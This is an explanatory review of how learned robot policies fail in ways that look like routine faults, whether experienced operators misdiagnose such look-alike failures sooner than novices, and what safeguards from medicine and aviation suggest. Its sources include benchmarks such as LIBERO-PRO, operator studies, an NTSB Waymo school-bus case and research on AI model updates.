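All three kinds of disturbance have made policies fail in tests. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) disturbed seven policies in 22 ways and measured how much of its normal success each one kept. Delaying the commands by one to five control steps left the policies with 48% of their normal success on average, and the longest delay left them with between 16% and 45%. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT and one other policy with almost no success, while the other five kept 60% or more of theirs. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the camera's position and angle, and the success rate fell from 94% to 16% for π0,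 the predecessor of π0.5, and from 97% to 60% for OpenVLA-OFT.

These tests counted completed tasks and did not record whether the arm paused. They show that each cause reduces the number of tasks completed, but not how often the causes look the same on a screen.

### Two objects that fall

Abbas and Seraj recorded a clearer case in a simulator. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 64 attempts. It nearly always picked up the cube first, lifted it a few centimetres and let go well short of the bowl. Someone watching on a screen could easily mistake this for a poor grip.

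To find the cause, Abbas and Seraj took 21 recorded moments at which the policy released the cube too early. They reran the policy on each with a different wording but the same pictures and arm position. Renaming the cube made no difference. When they moved "in the bowl" next to the cube, as in "put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", only one to three of the 21 releases remained. They concluded that the policy had taken the banana to be the object that belonged in the bowl. On 64 new attempts, the same policy succeeded 57 times with the clearer wording and 13 times with the original.

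The policy also dropped a mustard bottle in 13 of 16 attempts to move it to a bin. Its decisions in those attempts looked right, but it held the bottle by the cap, and the bottle slid out. Both the cube and the bottle fell while being carried, but a new wording could prevent only the cube's fall. A log of the gripper commands would distinguish the two failures, because the policy commanded the gripper to open while it was holding the cube. Someone who has spent years with robots that lose their grip has good reason to suspect the grip first, but would be right only about the bottle.

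Across 16 tasks with 16 attempts each, the policy failed 159 times, and the simulator recorded "wrong object first" in 82 of those failures. The simulator over-counts this event. It recorded it in 8 of the 16 cube-and-banana attempts, although in the larger set of 64 attempts the arm went for the cube first in all but one. In the marker-in-mug task, the gripper closed and missed in 6 of 16 attempts.

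A missed grasp matters less if the controller checks the scene afterwards. *VLCP* (2026) describes a system that controls a robot by writing code and missed at least one grasp in 55 of 75 pick-and-place attempts. The version that checked the scene between blocks of code often recovered, while a version that ran its code without checking never did. *FocusVLA* (2026) shows a learned policy that continued the task after the object fell, moving the arm to the target and "placing" an object it was no longer holding.

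Researchers with full access to a robot's records can't always tell why it failed. *RoboAware* (2026) attributed 29.8% of failures to unstable grasps and 16.7% to trouble with contact or insertion. It classed another 37.7% as "others" because the saved records did not show whether perception, planning, control or the success check was at fault.

### Repeating the trained movement

A robot arm that reaches for the wrong place may be going exactly where it went in training, even though it looks like poor aim. In the standard LIBERO test, objects are almost where they were in the training data, so a policy can score well by repeating the movements it learned.

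In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes to check for this. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still moved the salad dressing. Policies that scored over 90% on the standard test mostly failed when the researchers changed the objects' positions. In one group of tasks, π0 and an earlier version of OpenVLA-OFT scored zero, while π0.5 scored 38%. Fei and colleagues likewise found that policies tended to carry out the original task even when the instruction named a different object.

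In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues looked for the reason by swapping the positions of the requested object and another one, then recording where six policies first closed the gripper. Five almost always closed it where the requested object had been. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the requested object in 42 of 200 attempts.

The researchers then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, still moved to the original target, so the scene was determining where they went. π0, π0.5 and a related policy mostly moved to where the newly requested object had been in training, so the instruction was triggering a memorized location.

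π0.5 still linked the object's name to the correct part of the picture after the object had moved. The instruction can affect the robot's movements by two routes, one through the picture and one directly from the words. On a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route through the picture reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached objects in their usual places 199 times in 200. The direct route therefore seems to carry a remembered location, which nobody would notice until the object moved.

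In π0, the name did not follow the moved object, and blocking either route did not help. So two robot arms can make the same mistaken reach even though one policy has located the object and the other has not. This difference affects the remedy. Strengthening one route and weakening the other raised π0.5's success on one group of moved-object tasks from 17% to 41% without retraining, but a policy that hasn't located the object would probably need more training.

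Newer policies do better on the LIBERO-Plus changes, though similar changes still lower their success rates. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success overall, but 58.4% when the layout of objects changes and 60.9% when the camera view changes. The policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded on 80% of 10,030 variants, but on 61% of those in which the arm started from an unusual position.

The same behavior appears on real robots. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports 200 attempts with a physical arm, using two policies, π0.5 and LaWAM. In ordinary scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts and LaWAM in 16 of 20. When the researchers moved the target a little and put another object in its place, the two policies together succeeded once in 40 attempts.

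### Strange scenes and failing robots

Policies don't always fail when a scene looks unusual, so operators can't predict failures just by watching for unusual scenes. The table shows how OpenVLA-OFT performed in simulation under different kinds of changes. The results for backgrounds, camera position and starting position come from Fei and colleagues, and the others from *LIBERO-VPro*.

| Change | Success |
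|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Added object of the target's colour | 93% |
| Different backgrounds and surfaces | 92% |
| Target partly or wholly hidden in the pictures | 91% |
| Camera moved | 60% |
| Arm starts in a different position | 37% |
| Wrist-camera pictures out of date | 11% |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 4% |

A new background is easy to notice but has little effect on the policy's performance. Out-of-date pictures greatly reduce performance, but an operator with a separate live view might see nothing wrong. The most harmful change in the table leaves a tidy scene with an object exactly where one should be.

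Success in an unfamiliar scene doesn't always show that a policy is reliable. A policy that picks up a barely visible object has probably relied on where that object usually is, and relying on that position makes it fail when the object is somewhere else.

Policies also fail when nothing has changed. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the seven policies failed in 3% to 21% of undisturbed attempts. Abbas and Seraj found that rerunning the same policy from the same start reversed the outcome about a third of the time. In one task, π0.5 succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts, then in 8 of 16 on a rerun. So if an operator changes something after a failure and the next attempt succeeds, the operator has learned little about the cause.

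### How failures change people's view of a robot

Some failures also damage people's confidence in a robot more than others. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before and after the first video, participants bet $2 on either the robot's success or a coin toss and rated how sure they were. The bet and the rating together gave a score from −5 to 5.

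The researchers borrowed Reason's terms but applied them to what the robot did. In the "slip", the gripper failed to open and pushed the bottle along. In the "lapse", the arm froze above the bottle for 15 seconds. In three "mistakes", the robot smoothly moved the wrong object. Among people who saw only a failure, the average score changed as follows:

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
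| Pushed the bottle without grasping it | −3.4 |
| Froze | −2.5 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.7 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.7 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.2 |

The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak, because the overall difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068). With about 30 people in each group, the order of neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance.

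Forty-two percent of the people who watched the robot throw away the thermos said it had done the job, although the water bottle was still on the table. Many who saw a lapse or a mistake said that the robot had "difficulty physically moving the water bottle". Violette and colleagues suggest that people take errors of understanding for physical ones. A viewer might do the same with the dropped cube. But people could have said the robot had difficulty moving the bottle simply because the bottle had not moved.

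After two more videos of the robot succeeding, 95% of all participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. They were members of the public watching short clips, so the study provides little evidence about how trained operators judge a robot they know.

### Which failures are true look-alikes?

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes control errors, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object, from semantic errors, in which the robot does something sensible that doesn't match the instruction. People can often see a control error without knowing the instruction, but they need the instruction to spot a semantic one. Seeing an error doesn't always reveal its cause. The dropped cube, for example, looked like a control error but came from a misread instruction.

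That drop is a look-alike because it resembles a poor grip but needs a different response. A run of missed grasps is another, when the cause is a knocked camera or the controller's own readings and the operator is used to blaming the policy. The robot may also return to the place it learned in training, which looks like poor aim if the spot is empty and like a normal pick if something else is there. The hardest case to notice is the wrong object in the right place, which looks like success. In *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), the robot had grasped and placed an object in 88% of the attempts that failed to complete the task.

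Whether such a case is unusual depends on the robot and the task. For π0.5 with the cube and the banana, misreading the instruction was the usual cause of a drop, and an operator who worked only on that task would soon learn to suspect it.

Other failures don't resemble any routine event. A gripper may close on a bare table, an arm may move to a basket with its gripper empty and then open it, or a robot may start acting on an instruction of random letters. An operator with a clear view will know that something is wrong, even without knowing why. If the view is poor, though, a gripper closing on a bare table looks like any other missed grasp.

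## Do experienced robot operators misread new failures sooner than novices?

Suppose two remote operators watch a warehouse robot arm drop a bag of peas. One has worked with robot arms for ten years and seen hundreds of bags slip from a weak grip. The other started on Monday. This time the grip was fine, and the bag fell because the policy misread the instruction and opened the gripper. The experienced operator may be more likely than the novice to blame the grip. That could mean that experienced operators name the wrong cause in more look-alike failures, settle on it sooner, or take longer to give it up once evidence that distinguishes the two causes is available.

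No published study appears to test this question directly. A direct test would show experienced and inexperienced operators the same failures of a learned policy, including some that resemble a routine fault, and record what each person thought the cause was. Each of the closest studies lacks part of this design.

In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) define experts and novices by the information they saw on screen rather than by their experience. Participants in a browser game read a robot's request for help and tried to carry it out. "Experts" saw a key to the controls or the names of parts and rooms, while "novices" did the same tasks without them. Experts succeeded in 76.2% of trials and novices in 47.9%. Missing information alone can therefore produce a large gap in success rates, so a study of experience would have to give both groups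 the same documentation.

In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled. Depending on the case, the person's action was better than what the robot was about to do in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so even practised people often failed to improve on it. The study included no novices for comparison. Stalls are also easy to notice, but a robot can pack the wrong item without stalling.

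### Twenty-seven people and four tunnels

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison by experience. The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Each supervised a simulated tracked robot that was exploring tunnels by itself. They could see its camera images and the map it was building, and could help by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to.

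The researchers afterwards grouped participants by their questionnaire answers. Eleven were novices with little or no background in robotics or AI. Eleven were intermediates, who knew something of the field but were new to this simulator. The five experienced participants had used the simulator for one to five years.

In each tunnel, everyone watched the same recorded run and could step in only once, by setting a waypoint. The run stopped when they did, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint. In three tunnels the robot got stuck: in a narrow passage, at a dead end, and near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the fourth it kept driving, but at a junction it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one.

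| Group | When they stepped in | Ground covered afterwards | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Earliest | No clear gain over the robot alone | 7.0 |
| Intermediates | Later | More than the robot alone | 4.2 |
| Experienced | Later | Most, narrowly ahead of the intermediates | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or coming close to a wall. Experienced participants gave the robot time to free itself, and when they stepped in, they directed it away from the trouble. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage.

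The novices acted more hastily and their help did less good, but this doesn't necessarily count against the hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues measured when people acted, which may be long after they decided what was happening. An experienced operator could think "stuck, but it will get itself out" within a second and then wait for half a minute. If that quick reading is wrong, the wait is lost time.

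Whether an operator should wait out a stall depends on how often the robot recovers. Suppose it frees itself from nine stalls in ten, and the other one looks the same for the first twenty seconds. An operator who has learned this will rightly wait through the nine, but will also wait through the real failure. A novice who steps in at once will catch that failure early but interrupt nine recoveries. So the patience that helped in these tunnels could delay the response to a look-alike failure. The experiment can't show whether it does, because it included no stalls that looked alike but ended differently.

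The already explored tunnel was the closest to a look-alike case. The robot was driving normally, but the map showed that something was wrong. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake, and Jiang and colleagues do not say which groups these participants came from. The robot covered more ground in this tunnel when left alone than after people intervened. Its mistake came near the end of the run, so many people had probably already used their one intervention on something harmless.

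Novices were as confident as the experienced participants, though the novices' help did no measurable good, so the confidence scores don't suggest that experience makes people unusually sure of themselves. But the scores cover people's interventions in general and don't measure how sure anyone was while misreading a particular failure.

### How far the tunnel result can be trusted

Jiang and colleagues point out that five experienced participants is a small group, and that allowing only one intervention per run hides how people would have changed their minds. Because of that second limit, the study can't show whether experienced operators take longer to correct an error. The experienced participants also already knew the simulator. The failures were of known kinds, modelled on difficulties from earlier field trials, so nobody had to interpret a new failure of a learned policy.

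The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the analysis treated each person's four runs as if four different people had done them. Twenty-seven people in four tunnels gave 108 intervention times. Subtracting the 12 averages (three groups in four tunnels) leaves the published figure of 96 residual degrees of freedom, the amount of information left for estimating the variation within groups. A comparison between groups of people should use 24, which is 27 people minus three group averages.

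How much this matters depends on how consistent people are. If *r* is the correlation between one person's times in different tunnels, the published test statistic for expertise, F = 5.35, shrinks to roughly:

5.35 / (1 + 3*r*)

With 24 degrees of freedom, F must exceed 3.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level. F falls below that once the correlation *r* passes about 0.19, which is plausible because someone who is patient in one tunnel will probably be patient in the next. The evidence that novices step in earlier is therefore weak, though the finding may be right.

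The result for ground covered is weaker still. Its F of 2.97 falls just short of the 3.01 threshold even if people were not consistent at all. The confidence ratings avoid this problem because each person counted once, but they are missing for eight of the 27 people.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus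 during the stop, at least one of them just before the agent answered, and there was no crash.

Several kinds of error could explain the agent's wrong answer. The agent may have mistaken a loading bus for a parked one, which would be misrecognition. The flashing lights may not have shown clearly in the pictures, leaving the agent without the evidence needed. The agent may also have pressed the wrong button, or seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus wasn't loading. The NTSB account doesn't give the agent's reasons or experience, so the incident can't be counted as expert misrecognition.

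The NTSB's account, dated 3 March 2026, is preliminary. It described a wrong answer, but the board was still working out the probable cause. Two days later, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet incorrectly headlined its report *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The board later added an incident of 25 March to the same investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and the board does not appear to have published a probable cause yet.

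The car's software is also under suspicion. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 over a defect that could make them pass a stopped school bus after slowing or stopping. On 9 November 2026 the American road-safety regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said its fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A remote agent's mistake may therefore explain the January incident but few of the others.

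The case does show how little information a remote operator may have. The agent was answering a yes-or-no question framed by the car's software. Robots increasingly write their own requests for help. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a message telling the remote operator what has failed and what to do about it. If that message names the wrong fault, a veteran and a novice both start with the same wrong idea and differ only in how readily they doubt it, if they differ at all.

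### When an update changes the faults

The technician's cold store broke down in much the same ways for fifteen years. A robot's learned policy can acquire new faults overnight when its developers retrain it, even though the robot looks the same. The operator's knowledge of how the robot fails may then be out of date.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed the problem with a simple game. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a pattern that players could learn. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so one unexpected error cancelled the earnings from four successes. Players who distrusted the advice could pay to have the answer worked out.

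After 75 of the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Players did better if the new version made errors only where the old one had, but if it made new kinds of error, they did worse than players whose AI had never improved, because they kept trusting it where it used to be reliable.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users know with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

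Suppose the old version is right on 80 objects in 100 and the new one on 85. If the new one still gets 72 of the original 80 right, its score, the share of the old version's correct answers that it keeps, is 0.9. It makes eight errors on objects that users had learned to leave to it. Real updates can score much lower. The researchers retrained simple models on 25 times as much data for three tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital. Every model became more accurate overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the old one's correct answers.

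The game was designed so that players could become skilled only at predicting the AI, not at judging the objects, and no players joined after the update. It shows that knowledge of the old version lost its value, but not that having this knowledge was worse than having none. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that unexplained updates cause the most trouble for users who were already familiar with a system and confident in it. This is a version of the hypothesis about veterans, but the paper supports it with argument rather than a comparison with newcomers.

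Robot policies already change while people are using them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that pool their results, retrain a shared policy and receive updates as they work, so two robots side by side may be running different versions. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. On one task, packaging phones, the 96-robot fleet raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%, which means two failures in 120 attempts instead of 25. An operator would have much less to correct, but also far fewer chances to learn what the remaining failures look like.

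Retraining can also make a policy forget things it used to do well. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that as the policy practised a wider range of tasks, methods that learned to score its actions prevented forgetting and improved its performance on tasks it had not practised. Training it only to copy its own successful attempts did not protect it in the same way. An operator who sees only the practised tasks would get no warning that the policy was getting worse at other tasks.

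People can miss that an update has made an agent worse when they judge it on a familiar example. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. Most of them then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw both versions on the board they had just used to correct it chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. People who saw a board on which the versions differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. None of the participants were experts, so the experiment doesn't show whether experienced operators would do better.

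### Why a long record can slow correction

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, looked at how people revise their opinion of an AI after seeing each of its answers marked right or wrong. In 67.3% of 7,200 trials, the person's stated estimate of its accuracy did not move at all. That sounds stubborn, but often very little movement was called for. The researchers compared people with a formula based on Bayes' rule:

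new estimate = (*S* × old estimate + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures)

*S* is the number of observations the old estimate counts as. For someone who starts at 80% with *S* = 10, one more success should raise the estimate to only 81.8%, a change the person might not bother to report. People were more likely to change their estimates after more surprising results.

The formula also shows how long experience could make an operator slower to recognize a change. Suppose a veteran has watched 1,000 runs of a policy and a newcomer has watched ten, and both estimate its success rate at 80%. An update then cuts the true rate to 40%, and over the next 20 runs they see eight successes and 12 failures. The newcomer's estimate falls to 53%, while the veteran's falls only to 79%. The veteran's calculation would be correct if the policy hadn't changed. A veteran who knew about the update, and so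 gave the old record the weight of only ten runs, would also reach 53%.

The same record could make the veteran quicker to suspect a change. If the policy still succeeded 80% of the time, the chance of 12 or more failures in 20 runs would be about 1 in 10,000. Someone who knows the old rate precisely can tell that something is badly wrong, while a newcomer with only a vague idea of it may blame bad luck. So experience slows correction if the operator only averages results, but speeds it if the operator asks whether the results still fit the old policy. Klein's and Reason's theories disagree on this same point, and the formula doesn't show which kind of person a veteran operator tends to be.

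### The arguments on each side

The best argument that experienced operators misread new failures sooner is that many of them learned on conventional robots, whose drops and stalls usually have mechanical or network causes. The diffusion model predicts that an expert who sees only the misleading features will be wrong faster and more often than a novice. There is also a precedent in medicine, where second-year residents became less accurate after a similar case, while first-years became more accurate.

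That precedent is weak, since the two groups were a year apart and most later comparisons found no such difference. The chess results suggest the opposite, because strong players did at least as well as weak players on the same position, even though a familiar solution kept many of the strong players from finding the better move.

Another weakness of the hypothesis is its assumption that novices have no ready explanation for a dropped bag. Anyone who has dropped one knows what a poor grip looks like. In a study by Violette and colleagues, many members of the public who saw a robot choose the wrong object described it as having physical trouble with the right one. If novices start with the same wrong idea from everyday life, veterans can't be much more prone to it, and may be less prone if they know where to look for another cause.

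The disagreement is mainly about whether experience has taught operators which cue distinguishes a new failure from a familiar one. A veteran who routinely checks the log of gripper commands will see at once that the policy opened the gripper. A veteran who has never needed the log is like the technician with her lamp. Both can have the same years of service, which may be why years of experience predict errors so poorly in other fields.

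It is plausible that experienced operators misread new failures that look familiar sooner than novices do, because experienced people tend to reach any interpretation sooner, right or wrong. The claim that they misread these failures more often has the least support from present evidence. Whether they take longer to correct the error is the most open question of the three, though slower correction seems most likely after an update that nobody has told them about.

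### An experiment that could decide it

An experiment could use recorded runs of a robot arm packing orders, shown to veterans and to novices who have had a few hours' training on the controls. Both groups would get the same written guide to possible faults. Among many uneventful runs, they would meet failures of three kinds:

- **Familiar.** A bag slips out while the gripper stays closed.
- **Look-alike.** A bag falls in much the same way, but because the policy misread the instruction and opened the gripper.
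- **Plainly odd.** In full view, the gripper closes on a bare table and the arm carries nothing to the box.

The familiar and look-alike failures would come in matched pairs, filmed so that operators couldn't tell them apart from the camera view alone. Half of each group would see one version of a pair and half the other. Operators could open the log of gripper commands with one click, and the researchers would record who checked it for the cue. For those who didn't, the arm would repeat the drop 20 seconds later with the gripper visibly open, so that everyone eventually got contrary evidence.

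Look-alikes have to be rare, or people will learn to expect them. A session of 80 runs might have 50 without a failure, 18 familiar failures, six look-alikes and six odd failures.

Operators would name the most likely cause as soon as they had one in mind, rate their confidence, and be free to change their answer. They would choose a response separately, so that deciding and acting aren't measured together, as they were in the tunnels. The researchers should also time noticing a failure separately from explaining it. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) did this with videos of robot failures. It timed how long people took to find the moment of failure, then showed them that moment and timed their explanation.

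Each view of experience predicts a different pattern:

| If experience… | Familiar failures | Look-alike failures | Plainly odd failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes the error more common | Veterans more accurate | Veterans wrong more often than novices | Veterans no worse |
| only speeds up the reading | Veterans faster | Equal errors, but veterans make them sooner | Veterans no slower |
| slows correction | Veterans more accurate | Veterans keep the wrong cause longer after the cue appears | No extra delay |
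| protects | Veterans more accurate | Veterans wrong less often and quicker to recover | Veterans more accurate |
| makes people generally careless | Veterans worse | Veterans worse | Veterans worse |

The odd failures help distinguish the last row from the others. If veterans also did badly on those, resemblance to a familiar fault could not be the reason for their mistakes. The first three rows can all be true, since someone may be wrong more often, sooner and for longer.

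A short test beforehand would measure whether each person knows what the gripper log means. If test scores predicted the errors and years of experience did not improve the prediction, missing knowledge would be the better explanation, as the later studies of residents suggest. The veterans should include both people who have worked with learned policies and people who know only conventional robots, because the hypothesis is most plausible for the second group.

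The experiment would need many more veterans than the tunnel study had. Suppose novices misread 40% of the look-alikes and veterans 55%, and that people in the same group differ by about 15 percentage points. If each person saw six look-alikes, the researchers would need about 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five veterans and 11 novices, the gap would have to be nearly 40 points for them to detect it reliably.

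Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the cause, because people who stay in a job for ten years differ from newcomers in other ways. A companion experiment could randomly assign beginners to watch either several hundred runs of one policy or only a few, then give everyone the same look-alikes. A few days of practice can't reproduce ten years of experience, but any difference between the groups would be due to the practice.

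This companion experiment could also test the effect of updates. Halfway through, the researchers would switch to a retrained policy that drops bags mostly because it misreads instructions, and tell only half of the practised group about the change. They would also add a group of newcomers who use only the new policy, a comparison that was missing from the game with the defective objects. If outdated knowledge does harm, the practised people who weren't told should blame the grip more often than the newcomers, and those who were told should do so less. If the untold group instead noticed the change before the newcomers worked out the new fault, their experience would have given them the earlier warning that Klein's theory predicts.

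## What helps people notice that a familiar reading is wrong?

The technician in the cold store could have noticed her mistake by looking at one lamp. Her employer could have made that more likely in several ways. It could have taught her how a leak at the defrost hour differs from a defrost, or forbidden anyone to silence the alarm before checking the lamp. It could also have had a colleague read the panel without hearing her diagnosis, or fitted a second alarm that sounds when the store is warm and the lamp is dark. Researchers have tested all these kinds of measures, but mostly on doctors and hardly at all on people who supervise robots.

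### Teaching the differences in advance

The strongest evidence that preparation helps comes from a randomised trial in which Mamede and colleagues tried to "immunise" residents against a recently seen diagnosis. The 91 participants were second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. In a two-hour exercise, some worked on diseases that cause lasting diarrhoea and the rest on diseases that cause jaundice.

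For each written case, the residents gave a diagnosis and then compared it with the alternatives in a table. For each disease, they listed the findings for it, the findings against it, and the expected findings that were missing. They underlined findings that several of the diseases share and circled those that belong to only one. Afterwards they checked their tables against ones that four specialists had filled in, and marked the distinguishing findings they had overlooked.

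A week later, the residents read a few diagnosed cases, including one of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. They then diagnosed six new cases, with no reminder of the exercise. One set of three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and the other resembled viral hepatitis, but all six patients had something else. Each resident had just read a case that resembled only one of the sets. In the earlier exercise, each had also practised on the diseases in only one set. The table gives average scores, where 1 is a fully correct diagnosis.

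| Test cases | Resident had practised on these diseases | Resident had not |
|---|---|---|
| Resembled a case just read | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Did not resemble it | 0.41 | 0.36 |

After reading a similar case, residents without the relevant practice wrongly repeated its diagnosis in an average of 0.60 of the three cases, compared with 0.30 for residents who had practised.

The practice clearly helped after a similar case (p = 0.004), while the small gain on the other cases could easily be due to chance. Mamede and colleagues conclude that it protected residents against the bias. The evidence that it did more than teach them these diseases is weaker. If practice helped equally with and without a similar case, the two groups of residents would have the same average score. The group that scored 0.40 and 0.36 averaged 0.38, and the group that scored 0.24 and 0.41 averaged 0.33, but this difference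 was not significant (p = 0.17). A hospital that wants fewer wrong diagnoses would benefit whether the practice protected residents against the bias or only taught them these diseases.

The exercise covers one group of diseases at a time, and specialists have to write the cases and tables. Mamede and colleagues expect that doctors would need to repeat it, and that experienced doctors might gain less because they already know more of the distinguishing findings. The exercise can't prepare anyone for a look-alike that nobody has described yet. *Prevention of bile duct injury*, a 2014 review, notes that some surgeons injure far fewer ducts than others, and similarly recommends finding out what expert surgeons know and teaching it to novices.

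### Teaching people about bias

A general course on biases would cost less than separate training for each kind of situation, if people could apply it to all of them. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Training reduced biased answers by 0.26 standard deviations on average, so about 60% of trained people would do better than the average untrained person. All the trials had weaknesses in their methods or described their methods unclearly, and it is uncertain whether the benefit extends beyond the classroom.

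Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) point out in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* that training to reduce cognitive bias is useful in practice only if it lasts and carries over to new settings. The 2026 review *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* concludes that many current methods in medicine do little or nothing to improve diagnostic accuracy.

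A likely reason is that a warning about bias doesn't tell people where to look. Even if the technician had suspected that she was jumping to conclusions, she would still have needed to think of the lamp. Experiments with checklists partly support this explanation. *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes a 2013 experiment in which a list of possible diseases made medical students more accurate, especially on difficult cases. A general checklist against bias had no significant effect. But in a 2019 experiment, neither kind of list helped residents and cardiology fellows interpret heart traces.

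In the only trial in the table done in ordinary clinical work, a list of diseases also didn't help. In another experiment, a checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only if they could gather more information while using it. Similarly, a reminder to check the lamp wouldn't help someone who can't see the panel.

### Requiring proof before a step that is hard to undo

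Some professions don't rely on people to become suspicious. They require positive evidence that the familiar reading is right before anyone acts on it.

In gallbladder surgery, the main bile duct can look like the cystic duct, so a surgeon who cuts unless something looks wrong will occasionally cut the wrong duct. In 1995 the American surgeon Steven Strasberg and his colleagues introduced the critical view of safety, under which a surgeon cuts nothing until three conditions hold:

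- The surgeon has cleared the fat and scar tissue from the triangle between the liver, the gallbladder and the ducts.
- The lower part of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
- Exactly two structures, the cystic duct and its artery, run into the gallbladder.

Clearing the tissue around and behind the structures gives the surgeon a chance to see where they really go. This requires extra dissection, and sometimes the surgeon can't finish it. According to *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety*, surgeons can't get this view in about 10% of operations. Failing to get it is a sign that the surgeon should consider a different operation, such as removing only part of the gallbladder.

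How often surgeons obtain the critical view of safety varies widely between hospitals. Alnoor, Obadiel and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Influencing the Achievement of the Critical View of Safety*, report that surgeons in Yemen obtained it in only 31 of 97 operations. *Surgical Repair of Bile Duct Injuries Due to Cholecystectomy* mentions that about 20% of surgeons accepted the principles but struggled to meet all three conditions.

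The outcome data are encouraging but weak. *Critical View of Safety* describes 309 operations by one surgeon, who photographed the view so that specialists could judge it later. She obtained it in 79.9% of patients (about 247), and none of them had a surgical complication. But if one operation in 1,000 injures a duct, there is a 78% chance of seeing no injuries in 247 operations even if the view did nothing to prevent them. If the injury rate were 1.5%, the top of the range that *Surgical Repair of Bile Duct Injuries* gives, that chance would be only about 2%.

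The comparison with her other patients isn't fair either, because the view was harder to obtain in people with an inflamed gallbladder or earlier surgery, whose operations are riskier anyway. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but it would need about 47,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from one injury in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The case for the critical view therefore rests mostly on what is known about how these injuries happen.

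Airlines use a similar rule for landings. By a set height, called an approach gate, the aircraft must be on the right path, near its planned speed, descending at a moderate rate and ready to land. If it isn't, the crew must go around. The gate is commonly 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. With this rule, the captain doesn't have to judge, late and under pressure, whether a bad approach can still be corrected. It is meant to prevent landings like that of the Boeing 737 that touched down at Burbank 42 knots too fast.

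Crews seldom follow this rule. The Flight Safety Foundation estimates that 3% to 4% of approaches break the limits and that crews go around on only about 3% of those. In 1,000 approaches, about 35 would break the limits and one crew would go around. A go-around uses fuel and time and carries risks, whereas nearly all the crews who continue land safely. Each safe landing makes the limits look too strict, so the misleading experience that the rule should guard against can also undermine the rule.

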